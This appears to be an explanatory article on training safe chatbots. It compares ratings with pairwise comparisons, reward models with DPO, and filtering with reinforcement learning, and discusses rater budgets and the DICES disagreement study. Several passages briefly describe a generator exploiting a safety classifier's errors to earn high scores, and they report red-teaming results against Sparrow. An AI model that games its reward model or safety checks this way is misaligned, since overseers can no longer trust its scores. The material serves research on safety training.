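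Bansal and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to different qualities when they see two replies together. In one example, the people comparing replies chose a dense one and found the other dull, while the people rating them marked the dense reply down for not following the instructions. Similarly, a lively reply could win a comparison despite breaking a written safety rule. But participants judged overall quality, with harmlessness as only one of several considerations, so the study doesn't show how often that happens.

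### What the theory assumes about raters' errors

Shah and colleagues also worked out mathematically when comparing should beat rating. They assume that each item has a true quality, w. A rating equals w plus a random error with standard deviation σ_r. A comparison of items A and B reports whether w_A − w_B, plus a random error with standard deviation σ_c, is above or below zero. Suppose raters make n judgements, spread evenly over d items. With the best possible method of estimation, the average squared error per item in the worst case is:

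- for ratings, d × σ_r² / n
- for comparisons, between 0.0008κ × d × σ_c² / n and (5/κ²) × d × σ_c² / n

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_c) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_c)), where B is the largest distance of any item's quality from the average and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Both errors shrink at the same rate as judgements accumulate, so which format is better depends on how noisy each one is. The theorem does not give the exact noise levels at which the better format changes. Since κ is never more than 1/4, the upper limit for comparisons is at least 80 × d × σ_c² / n. Comparisons are therefore certain to be better only if rating errors are at least about nine times as large as comparison errors. Shah and colleagues advise trying both formats on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise. For safety, the items could be replies that specialists have already judged.

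The result assumes that errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. It therefore leaves out differences in how strict and lenient raters use the scale, which are the main reason for preferring comparisons. It also leaves out mistakes that most raters share, such as trusting a confident but false answer.

Accuracy also depends on which pairs raters compare. According to *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), with d items and n comparisons, the total squared error is proportional to d²/n if raters compare all possible pairs equally often, or compare every item with one common item. If they compare each item only with the next in a chain, the error is at least proportional to d³/n. With 20 items, a chain needs far more comparisons for the same accuracy.

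All these results require a chain of comparisons linking every item to every other. Comparisons of chatbot replies usually do not meet that condition, because raters compare replies to the same conversation, so no judgement connects an answer about paracetamol with an answer about cooking. A reward model can relate such answers only by generalising from one conversation to another. Ratings put replies from all conversations on one scale, which a filter with a single threshold needs.

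In *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) assume that raters put replies in the right order on average but may exaggerate or understate the differences in quality. In their main example, a reply with true quality r, between 0 and 1, gets an average rating of r². Replies with qualities of 0.1 and 0.2 then get average ratings of 0.01 and 0.04. The gap shrinks from 0.1 to 0.03, which would make it harder to tell a bad reply from a worse one when ratings are noisy.

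Ji and colleagues measure how far the learned choice of replies falls short of the best choice. With n of these distorted ratings, the shortfall can shrink as slowly as 1/n^(1/4), even if the data cover every possible reply. With n undistorted comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, it shrinks roughly as fast as 1/√n, or faster. Halving the shortfall could therefore take 16 times as many ratings, but only about 4 times as many comparisons.

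That advantage depends on the assumption that only ratings are biased. When Ji and colleagues applied the same distortion to both formats, in a simple case with two possible replies, comparisons no longer had a provable advantage. The trainer needed less than 0.25σ² times as many ratings as comparisons, where σ² measures the noise in the ratings. If σ is 0.5, which is a lot of noise on a scale from 0 to 1, the trainer needs less than a sixteenth as many ratings as comparisons.

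The earlier theorem assumes that comparisons are unbiased. This second one also makes a questionable assumption, that comparisons are very noisy. Its calculation puts scores between 0 and 1 into the Bradley–Terry formula, so people would choose the better reply only 73% of the time even when the scores are as far apart as possible. Real raters would probably do much better when one reply is clearly safe and the other clearly dangerous.

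Ji and colleagues conclude that people's comparisons are probably less biased than their ratings, because methods based on comparisons have worked so well in practice. But systems such as InstructGPT differed from earlier ones in many other ways, so their success is weak evidence that comparisons are less biased.

### What happened when researchers trained models on each

One well-known result seems to favour comparisons. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared several kinds of training at Anthropic. Models trained on ranked preferences did much better than models trained only to imitate good examples. Training on binary judgements, such as "correct" or "incorrect", hardly improved on imitation.

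But the ranked and binary tests used different data. The ranked tasks were choosing the better of two summaries, the most sensible continuation of an event and the more pleasant of two situations. The binary tasks included predicting whether code would pass its tests and whether an action was morally acceptable. The results suggest which kinds of problem benefit from learning what to avoid, but they don't show whether people should rate or compare the same replies. Askell and colleagues also trained both kinds of model with the same pairwise loss, by pairing each correct label with an incorrect one, so they did not test a classifier trained on ratings in the usual way.

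In another experiment, Askell and colleagues did use the same data in ranked and binary form, in an extra training stage before the final fine-tuning. They collected pairs of better and worse texts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and for the binary version labelled the better text in each pair "good" and the worse one "bad". The binary version improved later accuracy by 5 percentage points more than the ranked version when fine-tuning used 500 pairs, and by 2 points more with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained on a detailed ranking, such as one of Reddit comments, has to unlearn part of it before learning a different one. However, the "good" and "bad" labels came from the comparisons, so this experiment did not test human ratings either.

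For HelpSteer2-Preference, raters both scored and compared the same replies. Three to five people normally judged each pair. They rated each reply on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Their preferences correlated closely with the differences in helpfulness ratings (0.90). But when two replies had the same helpfulness rating, the raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

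Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The ratings model used regression, which means that it learned to predict the helpfulness rating of a reply by reducing the squared error

(predicted rating − human rating)².

The comparison models used the Bradley–Terry loss. In one version, Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". They also trained a combined model, which learned from the ratings first and then from the weighted comparisons. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tests in which a model must score the better of two replies higher:

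| Reward model | Overall | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | 94.6% |
| Comparisons, ordinary loss | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% | 93.2% |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% | 94.3% |

The ratings model and the best comparison model were 0.3 points apart overall, too little to show that either format is better. The ordinary comparison model did somewhat worse, which suggests that developers lose useful information when they record only the winner. The combined model had the highest overall score of the four. Wang and colleagues raised that score to 94.1% by exaggerating the changes that the comparison stage had made to the model's parameters.

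The safety column is weak evidence about safety training. Those tests check whether a model ranks a refusal above an answer that complies with an unsafe request. Wang and colleagues trained on data with no unsafe content, so the models had to rely on what they had learned about general quality and on Llama's earlier training. RewardBench also consists entirely of pairs, so a model could get every test right without identifying when both replies are unacceptable.

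The ratings model's scores are easier to interpret, an advantage that RewardBench does not measure. They usually stay between 0 (not helpful) and 4 (perfectly helpful), while the final combined model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 and had no fixed meaning. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend ratings models for filtering data by a threshold and comparison models for reinforcement learning.

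The way replies are tested can also affect which kind of training appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained two reward models on judgements from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, using ratings for one and nearly twice as many comparisons for the other. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 replies from a small chatbot. When people compared the chosen replies with those of an older OpenAI model, the chatbot won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the ratings model and 45.1% with the comparison model. When people rated the replies separately, the gains were almost equal, at 5.0 points for the ratings model and 4.3 for the comparison model. A developer who trains on comparisons and tests only with comparisons may therefore overestimate the benefit.

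Ratings did better than comparisons in the translation study. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, then used each to improve a translation system. The system's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings and to 27.8 with the comparisons. The gap was about the same when they replaced the human judgements with ones calculated from reference translations, so it probably did not come from more reliable raters. It more likely arose because a graded rating contains more information, although the data set was small and the study tested translation quality, not safety.

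### Turning one kind of judgement into the other

Ratings are easy to convert into comparisons. If one reply has a 5 and another has a 3, the first becomes the preferred reply. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues did this in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), using people's agreement scores for statements meant to find common ground between them. A developer who already has ratings can therefore use methods designed for comparisons, including DPO.

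Converting ratings into comparisons wastes some of the data, however. Suppose raters judge five replies to one question and mark three safe and two unsafe. The five replies form ten pairs, but only six contain a safe reply and an unsafe one. The other four have no winner. If all five replies are unsafe, the question produces no usable pairs. A single mistaken rating can also put errors into several pairs.

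Converted pairs may be worse training data even when they have a winner. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that pairs made from ratings produced relatively poor Bradley–Terry models. They think people who rate replies one at a time don't look for the small differences they would notice in a direct comparison. This is consistent with the Mechanical Turk results, where numbers converted into comparisons contained more errors than direct comparisons.

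Comparisons cannot be converted into absolute ratings without further information. Askell and colleagues marked the better reply in each pair "good" and the other "bad". For the paracetamol question, this method would label the 6-gram reply "good" because the other reply is worse. It would also label the weaker of two excellent answers "bad". The labels may still be useful early in training, but not for deciding which replies a chatbot may send.

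A comparison form can let raters reject both replies. Raters for HelpSteer2-Preference could answer that neither reply was valid, but Wang and colleagues removed those answers before training. In a safety project, such answers would be among the most important to keep. Safe RLHF's cost model, for instance, learned from pairs in which both replies were unsafe.

*PaTaRM* (2025) describes a reward model that learns from comparisons but scores each reply separately, using criteria it writes for the task. Training rewards the model for scoring the preferred reply higher than the other one, so nobody has to provide absolute ratings. A developer who wanted to use these scores in a safety filter would still need some safety ratings to set the threshold.

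## Which approach does better when they are tested side by side?

Tests of Sparrow suggest that a chatbot follows safety rules best when its developers use reinforcement learning and also choose among sampled replies. Neither reinforcement learning nor direct optimisation is clearly better on safety. Reinforcement learning has produced the strongest general results, but some safety tests have favoured it and others have favoured direct optimisation. These tests often gave one method more data, more computing power or fresher replies.

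### One scorer, two uses

Suppose a developer has trained a safety classifier and must decide whether to use it as a filter or as a reward. A filter can only choose among the replies the generator produces. If each reply to a hostile question has a 90% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, there is an 18.5% chance (0.9¹⁶) that all of 16 samples will be unsafe. With 32 samples, the chance falls to 3.4%.

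Those figures hold only if every question is equally hard. If the generator instead gives unsafe replies 80% of the time to half the questions and every time to the other half, the average is still 90%, but all 16 samples are unsafe for 51.4% of questions. Extra samples barely help, because most failures come from questions the generator never answers safely.

The classifier's mistakes also limit the filter. Suppose it passes every safe reply and 5% of unsafe ones, and the system picks at random among the replies that pass. If 90% of the generator's replies are unsafe, 31% of the replies users receive will be unsafe, no matter how many the system samples. If 10% are unsafe, that figure falls to 0.6%. The same classifier therefore protects users far better when training has already made the generator safer.

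Reinforcement learning can make that improvement, but it can also exploit the classifier's errors, as described earlier. Filtering can exploit them less because it only chooses among n sampled replies, which makes any particular reply at most n times as likely as before. This keeps the KL distance from the original generator below log n. The tighter limit given earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n, comes from ranking all possible replies by score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that ranking, while the best of n falls at position u with density n × u^(n−1). The KL distance is the average logarithm of this density. For 16 replies, it is about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and ties between replies make it smaller.

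Errors are limited in a similar way. If the classifier misjudges 1 in 1,000 of the generator's replies, at most 16 in 1,000 of the replies chosen from batches of 16 can be misjudged. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and can turn a flawed reply that the generator used to write once in 1,000 times into its usual answer. The KL penalty for that change is 6.9 nats, or 0.69 points of reward when β is 0.1, so the change would still raise the total reward if the scorer overrated the reply by a full point.

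Filtering also takes extra computation for every message. A system that samples 16 replies per message generates 150,000 extra replies in answering 10,000 messages. Anthropic's training used about that many samples before its two reward models began to disagree. Each training sample takes more computation than an ordinary reply, because the system also has to update the network. Even if it took ten times as much, though, filtering would use more computation than training after 100,000 messages. So a filter that ties with reinforcement learning in a safety test may still be the wrong choice for a busy chatbot.

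### Ranking and reinforcement learning in Sparrow

Glaese and colleagues used the same chatbot, Sparrow, to test ranking sampled replies with two models, reinforcement learning against those models, and both methods together. The models were the rule model described earlier and a preference model trained on comparisons. For each comparison, participants saw several answers to one question, some with evidence from a web search and some without, and chose the one they liked most.

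The finished Sparrow uses both approaches. Participants who tried to make it break its rules succeeded 8% of the time, according to DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022). The original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often, which implies a rate of about a quarter. Sparrow also resisted these attacks better than the simpler approaches did, and participants preferred its answers more often than those of the baseline models.

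The preference result suggests that Sparrow did not follow the rules just by refusing everything. The low violation rate is also more convincing because people attacked the system and counted the violations. If the rule model had counted them, a low rate could have meant only that the generator had learned to get good scores from the model used to train it.

The threefold improvement doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone, because Sparrow could also look up evidence and choose among sampled answers, and it had two learned scorers. Sparrow's 8% also can't be compared with LaMDA's 4.8%, because the two chatbots had different rules and only Sparrow's attackers could react to its answers.

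The combination may have done well because reinforcement learning makes unsafe candidates rarer, and ranking can then remove many of those that remain. But both steps use the same scorers. If training has led the generator to produce replies that the rule model wrongly scores as acceptable, ranking by that model will not remove them.

### Several ways to use a user's verdict

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) compared ways for a chatbot to learn from yes-or-no ratings of single replies. The ratings recorded whether a user was satisfied, so the study measures how well each method uses ratings rather than how safe it makes a chatbot.

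Crowdworkers first proposed 1,108 kinds of task, such as finding child-friendly resorts or choosing gravel for a driveway. They then asked chatbots for help and said whether each reply was satisfactory. If it wasn't, they explained the problem in their own words and classified it as a poor search query, poor use of the search results, or something else. They also supplied a correction, which replaced the reply so that the conversation could continue despite a weak chatbot's mistakes. The collection has more than 14,000 conversations.

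Xu and colleagues trained a 311-million-parameter classifier to predict satisfaction and used it in two ways. The first was to rank sampled replies during a conversation. The second, which they call "reward-based learning", was to rank samples for the training conversations and fine-tune the generator to imitate the highest-ranked ones. This second method is much simpler than the reinforcement learning in Sparrow because it does not train the generator to avoid bad samples.

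They also tested DIRECTOR, a model that generates and scores text at the same time. One output layer gives the usual probability of each next token, and another estimates whether that token would lead to a satisfactory reply. At every step, the system multiplies the two values for each token and rescales the results. In an invented example, the first layer gives "mix" a probability of 60%, "avoid" 30% and "rinse" 10%, while the second gives them 0.05, 0.9 and 0.9. The combined probabilities are 8% for "mix", 69% for "avoid" and 23% for "rinse". DIRECTOR can therefore steer away from a bad reply after a few words, whereas a ranking system needs at least one of its complete sampled replies to be good.

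New conversations with crowdworkers gave these percentages of good replies for two chatbots of about 3 billion parameters, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR:

| What the chatbot learned from | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Verdicts, used to rank samples | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Verdicts, used to pick samples to imitate | 36.4% | – |
| Verdicts, used in DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
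| Written explanations of what was wrong | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to particular steps, such as the search | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to particular steps, plus verdicts in DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

DIRECTOR made the best use of the verdicts for both chatbots. Ranking and imitation look equally good for BlenderBot 2, but other measures favour ranking. Crowdworkers' average score for a whole conversation, out of 5, fell from 3.09 without feedback to 3.00 with ranking and 2.83 with imitation. In test conversations about familiar tasks, word overlap with reference replies rose from 14.7 to 15.8 with ranking but dropped to 14.2 with imitation. On unfamiliar tasks, it rose from 15.3 to 16.3 with ranking but dropped to 14.3 with imitation. So training the generator on the replies a scorer rates highest can work less well than leaving the generator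 unchanged and using the scorer as a filter.

Xu and colleagues suggest that DIRECTOR did better than ranking because ranking needs at least one good candidate reply to choose from. If so, ranking should help a strong chatbot more than a weak one. Ranking added 4.4 percentage points for SeeKeR, the stronger chatbot, and 2.9 for BlenderBot 2, but DIRECTOR's gains followed the same pattern, at 6.2 and 4.6 points. The stronger chatbot may have learned more from any kind of feedback.

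Written explanations beat ranking for BlenderBot 2 but did worse than ranking for SeeKeR. Corrected replies beat every verdict-only method on BlenderBot 2, but ranking and DIRECTOR both beat them on SeeKeR. Writing a correction takes longer than clicking a verdict, so the study doesn't show which is the better use of a fixed budget. The largest gains came from training DIRECTOR on both, so that it learned what to avoid from the verdicts and what to do from the corrections.

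For safety, the verdict would also have to mean something other than user satisfaction, because someone who wants instructions for a dangerous experiment may be very satisfied to get them.

### When attackers find something new

A side-by-side test usually measures chatbots at a single moment, but people keep finding new ways to provoke them. Meade, Gella and colleagues point out in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (2023) that when this happens, both safety filters and reinforcement learning need more data and training. An advantage of filters is that the developer can retrain the classifier without changing the generator.

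Meade and colleagues tried a quicker fix that doesn't require training the chatbot. Their system searches 42,000 conversations in which someone answered an offensive message well. It picks those most like the user's message and puts up to ten of them in the prompt, before the current conversation. The chatbot then tends to follow these examples.

People compared replies that OPT-30B, an open model, wrote with and without these examples. On messages from the same source as the examples, they judged the reply written with examples more prosocial 71% of the time and the one written without them more prosocial 9% of the time; the rest were ties. On messages from a different source, the figures were 57% and 14%. The examples therefore helped less with types of message they covered less well, a weakness this method shares with trained filters.

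Meade and colleagues report that the safer replies were no less engaging, but this held for only one of the two sets of messages. People found the replies with examples more engaging on the messages from the different source, by 54% to 27%, but preferred the plain replies on the other set, by 46% to 35%. The tests mainly covered toxic language, in exchanges of at most two turns. The researchers present the method as an addition to reinforcement learning, and a developer could use it as a stopgap while raters judge replies to the new attack.

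### Reinforcement learning against DPO

The 2024 comparison *Unpacking DPO and PPO* describes DPO as more efficient in computing, speed and engineering effort than PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, add that DPO has matched or beaten PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and at summarising, and is much simpler.

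Those tasks are narrow compared with answering whatever a user asks. Across the field, training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning has produced the strongest results, according to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025).

Safety results have been less consistent. Du and colleagues' version of DPO did worse on safety than the final Safe RLHF chatbot, while the direct method BSO did better than Safe RLHF's training.

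Neither result shows the effect of the training route alone. The final Safe RLHF chatbot had more computing power than Du and colleagues' chatbot and also had several rounds of fresh human judgements, so the gap may reflect the other chatbot's lack of such data as much as a weaker method. In the BSO test, the inventors of one method ran its rival, which may have favoured their own method, but they scored the replies with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models, which should, if anything, have favoured training that optimises such scores.

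Even when PPO and DPO start from the same generator and the same comparisons, testers must still choose a reward model and a set of prompts for PPO, neither of which DPO needs. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) treats better reward models and different training prompts as separate factors that could affect PPO's results. If PPO wins after a developer gives it a larger reward model or extra prompts about dangerous subjects, the algorithm may not be the only reason. DPO might have done as well with more comparisons on the same subjects.

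### Replies that nobody has rated

One possible reason for PPO's advantage is that DPO needs comparisons that cover more of the possible replies. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three possible replies in which DPO reaches its lowest loss and still produces a bad chatbot. In the example, the starting model writes replies A and B equally often and never writes C. A rater compares A with B and prefers A.

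| Generator | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One possible result of DPO | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Result of PPO | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The probability of B has fallen to zero, so the DPO loss cannot go any lower, even though A has also become less likely. PPO cannot produce this result, because the KL penalty is infinite for a reply that the starting generator would never write.

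Real language models give every reply some probability, so the protection is weaker in practice. Suppose the starting generator writes C one time in a million and the KL weight β is 0.1. PPO's KL penalty would then be about 1.2 points for the DPO result in the table and 0.07 for always writing A. The DPO result would come out ahead only if the reward model scored C at least 1.3 points above A. With Anthropic's β of 0.001, a difference of 0.013 points would be enough. Protection then depends almost entirely on whether the reward model scores C as bad, although no rater has judged it.

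One way to measure response coverage is to divide the probability that the trained generator gives to a reply by how often such replies occur in the rated data. A large ratio means the chatbot favors a kind of reply that people have seldom judged. DPO is reliable only if this ratio stays small for every reply that training might make likely, and its loss doesn't control which replies those are. With a strong enough KL penalty, reinforcement learning needs a small ratio only for replies near those of the starting generator. Filtering requires even less, because choosing among 16 samples cannot push the ratio above 16 if the rated replies came from the same generator and prompts.

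If poor coverage explains DPO's weaker results, DPO should improve when people keep rating its newest replies. Earlier evidence from other methods makes this plausible. Anthropic's assistant became more helpful when its reward model was trained on fresh conversations, even with the same number of comparisons. Xu and colleagues also retrained DIRECTOR on conversations with their improved chatbots. Its word overlap with the reference replies rose from 19.0 to 19.5 on familiar tasks and from 20.9 to 21.5 on unfamiliar ones. But the second round of conversations contained 70,351 chatbot replies for training, compared with 38,523 in the first, so the larger amount of data could explain that gain.

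New replies help only if a person or an accurate automated system judges them. In the same study, the imitation method trained the generator on its own new samples, but a small classifier chose those samples instead of a person. This method did worse than ranking on the word-overlap tests.

Another of Xu and colleagues' results seems to count against the need for coverage. BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion parameters, learned from feedback on chatbots with about 3 billion, and 64.8% of its replies were good. OPT-175B, which is the same size but lacked this training, reached 43.0% with five examples in its prompt. However, the feedback included people's corrections to the smaller chatbots' search queries and choice of sources. These corrections show any model what to do, whereas a judgment of a small model's reply is useful mainly to a model that might write something similar. BlenderBot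 3 also trained on other sets of conversations, which may account for part of the gain.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues start by asking why reward-model methods would do better than DPO. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and it may lose some. The generator's new replies add none, because no person judges them. DPO learns directly from the comparisons, so by this reasoning it should do at least as well.

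Of several explanations for why reinforcement learning often does better, theory and experiments best support the idea that judging a reply can be much easier to learn than writing one. Reinforcement learning benefits because it first learns to judge replies from human data, then searches only for generators that do well by a simple standard.

As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 possible standards for judging replies and a million possible ways of writing them. Each clear answer from a rater can rule out at most half of the remaining options, so about 10 answers could identify the right standard, while identifying the right way of writing would take about 20. If each standard has one best way of writing, at most 1,000 of the million ways are best by any standard. A developer who learns the standard first can ignore the rest. DPO searches all million at once and may settle on one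 that fits the ratings but isn't best by any simple standard.

The advantage therefore depends on people judging by a fairly simple standard. Where they don't, or where judging a reply is as hard as writing one, reinforcement learning should lose its advantage. It should help most with rules such as Sparrow's ban on pretending to be human, since a violation is easy to recognise but a good reply can take many forms. It should help less with questions about medication doses, because a scorer needs some medical knowledge to tell a correct dose from a dangerous one.

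Sparrow's results only partly fit this prediction. The rules that training failed to improve included those on medical advice and insults, though insults are usually easy to recognise. Glaese and colleagues suspected a shortage of data, which could explain both failures even if the rules did not differ in difficulty.

The satisfaction study gives some indirect support to the idea that judging replies is easier than writing them. Xu and colleagues' classifier improved both chatbots by choosing among their replies, though it had about a ninth as many parameters as the models that generated them. The small model had evidently learned something useful about judging that the larger ones did not apply when writing. But it was also trained on thousands of users' judgments that the original generators had not seen, which might explain the gain instead. DIRECTOR learned from the same judgments without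 a separate judging model and did better. It still had one output layer for judging and another for writing, so it may have kept much of the same advantage.

DeepMind found that even experts had difficulty verifying whether Sparrow's answers were correct, so it gave participants the easier task of judging whether an answer was plausible and supported by the evidence shown with it. They judged that Sparrow's answers met both criteria for 78% of factual questions. A generator trained on these judgements can learn to quote its sources faithfully, but also to repeat their mistakes.

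## Is it better to buy more careful ratings or more rated conversations?

For training, it is usually better to buy a wider range of rated conversations, as long as the raters are fairly accurate and new conversations are cheap. More raters per reply help most when a developer wants to test a chatbot or learn how much people disagree about a reply. Neither option corrects a mistake that all the raters share. Most of the experiments behind these findings used photographs or social media comments rather than chatbot replies.

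### One budget, two data sets

Suppose a developer can pay for 144,000 ratings. That is roughly the size of LaMDA's safety data, with three raters for each of 48,000 turns (a turn here means one reply by the chatbot). The same money could buy one rating for each of 144,000 turns. Suppose also that each rater is right 80% of the time and that raters make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is then right with probability

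0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

Now take a harm that occurs once in 50,000 turns. The chance that n turns contain no example of it is (1 − 1/50,000)ⁿ.

| | 48,000 turns, three raters each | 144,000 turns, one rater each |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 89.6% | 80% |
| Number of wrong labels | about 5,000 | about 28,800 |
| Chance that the rare harm is absent | 38% | 6% |
| Chance of at least one correctly labelled example | 58% | 90% |

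The wider set is far more likely to contain a correctly labelled example of the rare harm, even though each label is less reliable. But it would contain only about three examples of that harm on average, among tens of thousands of wrong labels. If 14% of replies are actually unsafe, as in LaMDA's data, single raters would correctly flag 11.2% of all replies and wrongly flag 17.2%. Only 39% of their "unsafe" labels would be right, compared with 58% if each label were the majority vote of three raters. A classifier can still learn from such labels if the rare harm resembles more common ones, but it may learn very little from three isolated examples.

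The calculation leaves out the cost of holding the conversations. If producing a turn costs as much as three ratings, the total cost per turn is equivalent to four ratings when it is rated once and six when it is rated three times. The same budget then buys only 1.5 times as many turns with one rating each as with three. The extra turns also need to come from new conversations. LaMDA's 48,000 rated turns came from about 8,000 conversations, and making those same conversations longer would have added many turns but little coverage.

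### Shared mistakes and provoked harms

Majority voting works because independent mistakes tend to cancel, so three raters who share every mistake do no better than one. Suppose each rater is still right 80% of the time, but all of them make the same mistake on 10% of replies, perhaps because a false medical claim sounds plausible. On the remaining replies, each rater is independently right 88.9% of the time. A majority of three is then right 86.9% of the time overall, and adding more raters could not raise that above 90%.

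In DICES, the later study of LaMDA conversations, even a majority of 104 raters passed many conversations that specialists had called unsafe, so adding more raters may change little. If the specialists' standard is the right one, a developer would need clearer instructions, better training or specialist raters to reach it.

Adversarial collection, in which people deliberately try to provoke unsafe replies, can make the harm appear more often. Suppose it raises the rate from once in 50,000 turns to once in 500. The smaller set will then contain about 96 examples and the larger one about 288. Both sets are likely to include the harm, so the developer can spend more on accuracy. Getting 96 examples from ordinary conversations would take about 4.8 million turns.

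But adversarial collection covers only what people think of trying. Specialists classified nearly 22% of the 350 DICES conversations as being about race, 14% about politics, 10% about gender, and 7% each about misinformation and medicine. They rated more than 40% as benign, although the participants had been trying to provoke the chatbot. Aroyo and colleagues chose the conversations partly by their safety labels, so these are not the exact shares in LaMDA's data. A harm that nobody thinks to provoke will be no more common in adversarial conversations than in ordinary ones, and may be rarer.

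### Evidence on labelling each example once

Researchers studied repeated labelling long before chatbots. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng and colleagues, 2008) showed that its value depends on how much a new unlabelled example costs relative to a label, according to a review of that work in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017). Later studies found that repeated labels help when raters' accuracy is below some threshold, and that their value also depends on how complex a pattern the classifier can represent.

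Khetan and colleagues added a way to find careless raters even when no two people label the same example. The usual method compares raters with each other, so with one label per example it has to assume that everyone is perfect. Theirs compares each rater with the classifier:

1. Train a classifier on the raw labels.
2. Treat its predictions as provisionally correct, and estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake.
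3. Use these estimates to calculate how likely each answer is for each example, then retrain the classifier with those probabilities as weights.

For instance, suppose safe and unsafe replies are equally common. An "unsafe" label from a rater who is right 95% of the time would count as 95% unsafe and 5% safe. The same label from someone who clicks at random would count as 50% of each, so the classifier would learn nothing from it.

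Their theory gives an upper limit on the classifier's extra error. For a fixed total number of labels, with r labels on each example, the limit is proportional to

√r / (1 − 2β),

where β is the average probability that the labels still leave on the wrong answer. More labels per example reduce β but increase √r, because fewer examples remain. With plenty of data and raters who are right 80% of the time, the expression is 2.78 for one label and 2.62 for three, so the theory slightly favours three. At 90% accuracy, it is 1.56 for one label and 1.93 for three. Khetan and colleagues calculate that labelling once is best when accuracy is at least 82.5%.

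These are limits on the error rather than predictions of it, and single labels did better in experiments than the theory suggests. In one test on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, about 20% of the simulated raters were always right and the rest guessed at random, so only about 28% of labels were right. One label per photograph still gave the best results for a fixed budget. But with the usual method of assessing raters, results improved as the number of labels per photograph rose from one to five.

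Khetan and colleagues also used real labels from MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which people had marked the objects. With a budget of 35,000 labels, one label per photograph was again best. When they used about nine labels on each of the 35,000 training photographs, majority voting scored 0.433 on a measure that combines missed objects and false detections, and their method scored 0.451. Both fell short of the 0.512 reached by training on the collection's final, corrected labels.

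This is good evidence for labelling more examples when each example has a correct answer and the categories are common. Safety ratings often meet neither condition. The method also assumes that a rater's accuracy does not depend on the particular example, but a rater may recognise every slur and still miss most dangerous medical advice.

### Where a second or third rating helps

A developer doesn't have to give every reply the same number of ratings. *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (2014) describes how to spend a budget one label at a time, choosing each item based on the labels collected so far. In its model, each item has a number θ, the share of a large and fully reliable crowd that would give it a positive label. Even careful workers will disagree, for example, about whether a photograph of someone who looks 18 shows an adult.

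The value of one more rating follows from this model if every θ is equally likely beforehand and the correct label is whatever most of the crowd would say:

| Ratings so far | Chance that the best guess is right | Average chance after one more rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
| One "safe", one "unsafe" | 50% | 69% |
| Three "safe" | 94% | 94% |

The first rating of a new reply helps the most, and a rating that breaks a tie helps nearly as much. A fourth rating after three "safe" ones doesn't help on average, because it cannot reverse the verdict. So a developer could collect one rating on most replies, a second when the first differs from the classifier's prediction, and a third if the two raters disagree.

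That plan treats all mistakes as equally serious. A wrong "safe" label on a reply about drug doses could do serious damage, so it may be worth asking a specialist even after three raters have agreed.

### Disagreement in the DICES study

Extra ratings can correct mistakes, but they can also show where people who understand a reply disagree about whether it is safe. Aroyo and colleagues designed DICES to study this disagreement, recruiting raters from twelve groups that combined three generations with four racial or ethnic categories. Every rater judged all 350 conversations, so differences between groups cannot come from differences in what they read. After the researchers removed unreliable raters, 104 remained, 57 women and 47 men. Of the 104, 25 were White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial.

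Another 990 conversations each received 60 to 70 ratings. The raters were 173 people in India and the United States, and each rated only some of the conversations.

The 350 conversations received 36,400 usable ratings, an average of 104 each, and a typical rating took two minutes. At three ratings per conversation, the same number would have covered more than 12,000 conversations. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

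The extra ratings revealed a racial difference in how raters judged one conversation, in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answered cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 61 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. Among White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

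If a developer picked three raters at random from people like the White raters, at least two would call the reply unsafe about 30% of the time. With people like the Black raters, that would happen 78% of the time. The label would depend heavily on who rated the conversation, even if nobody made a careless mistake.
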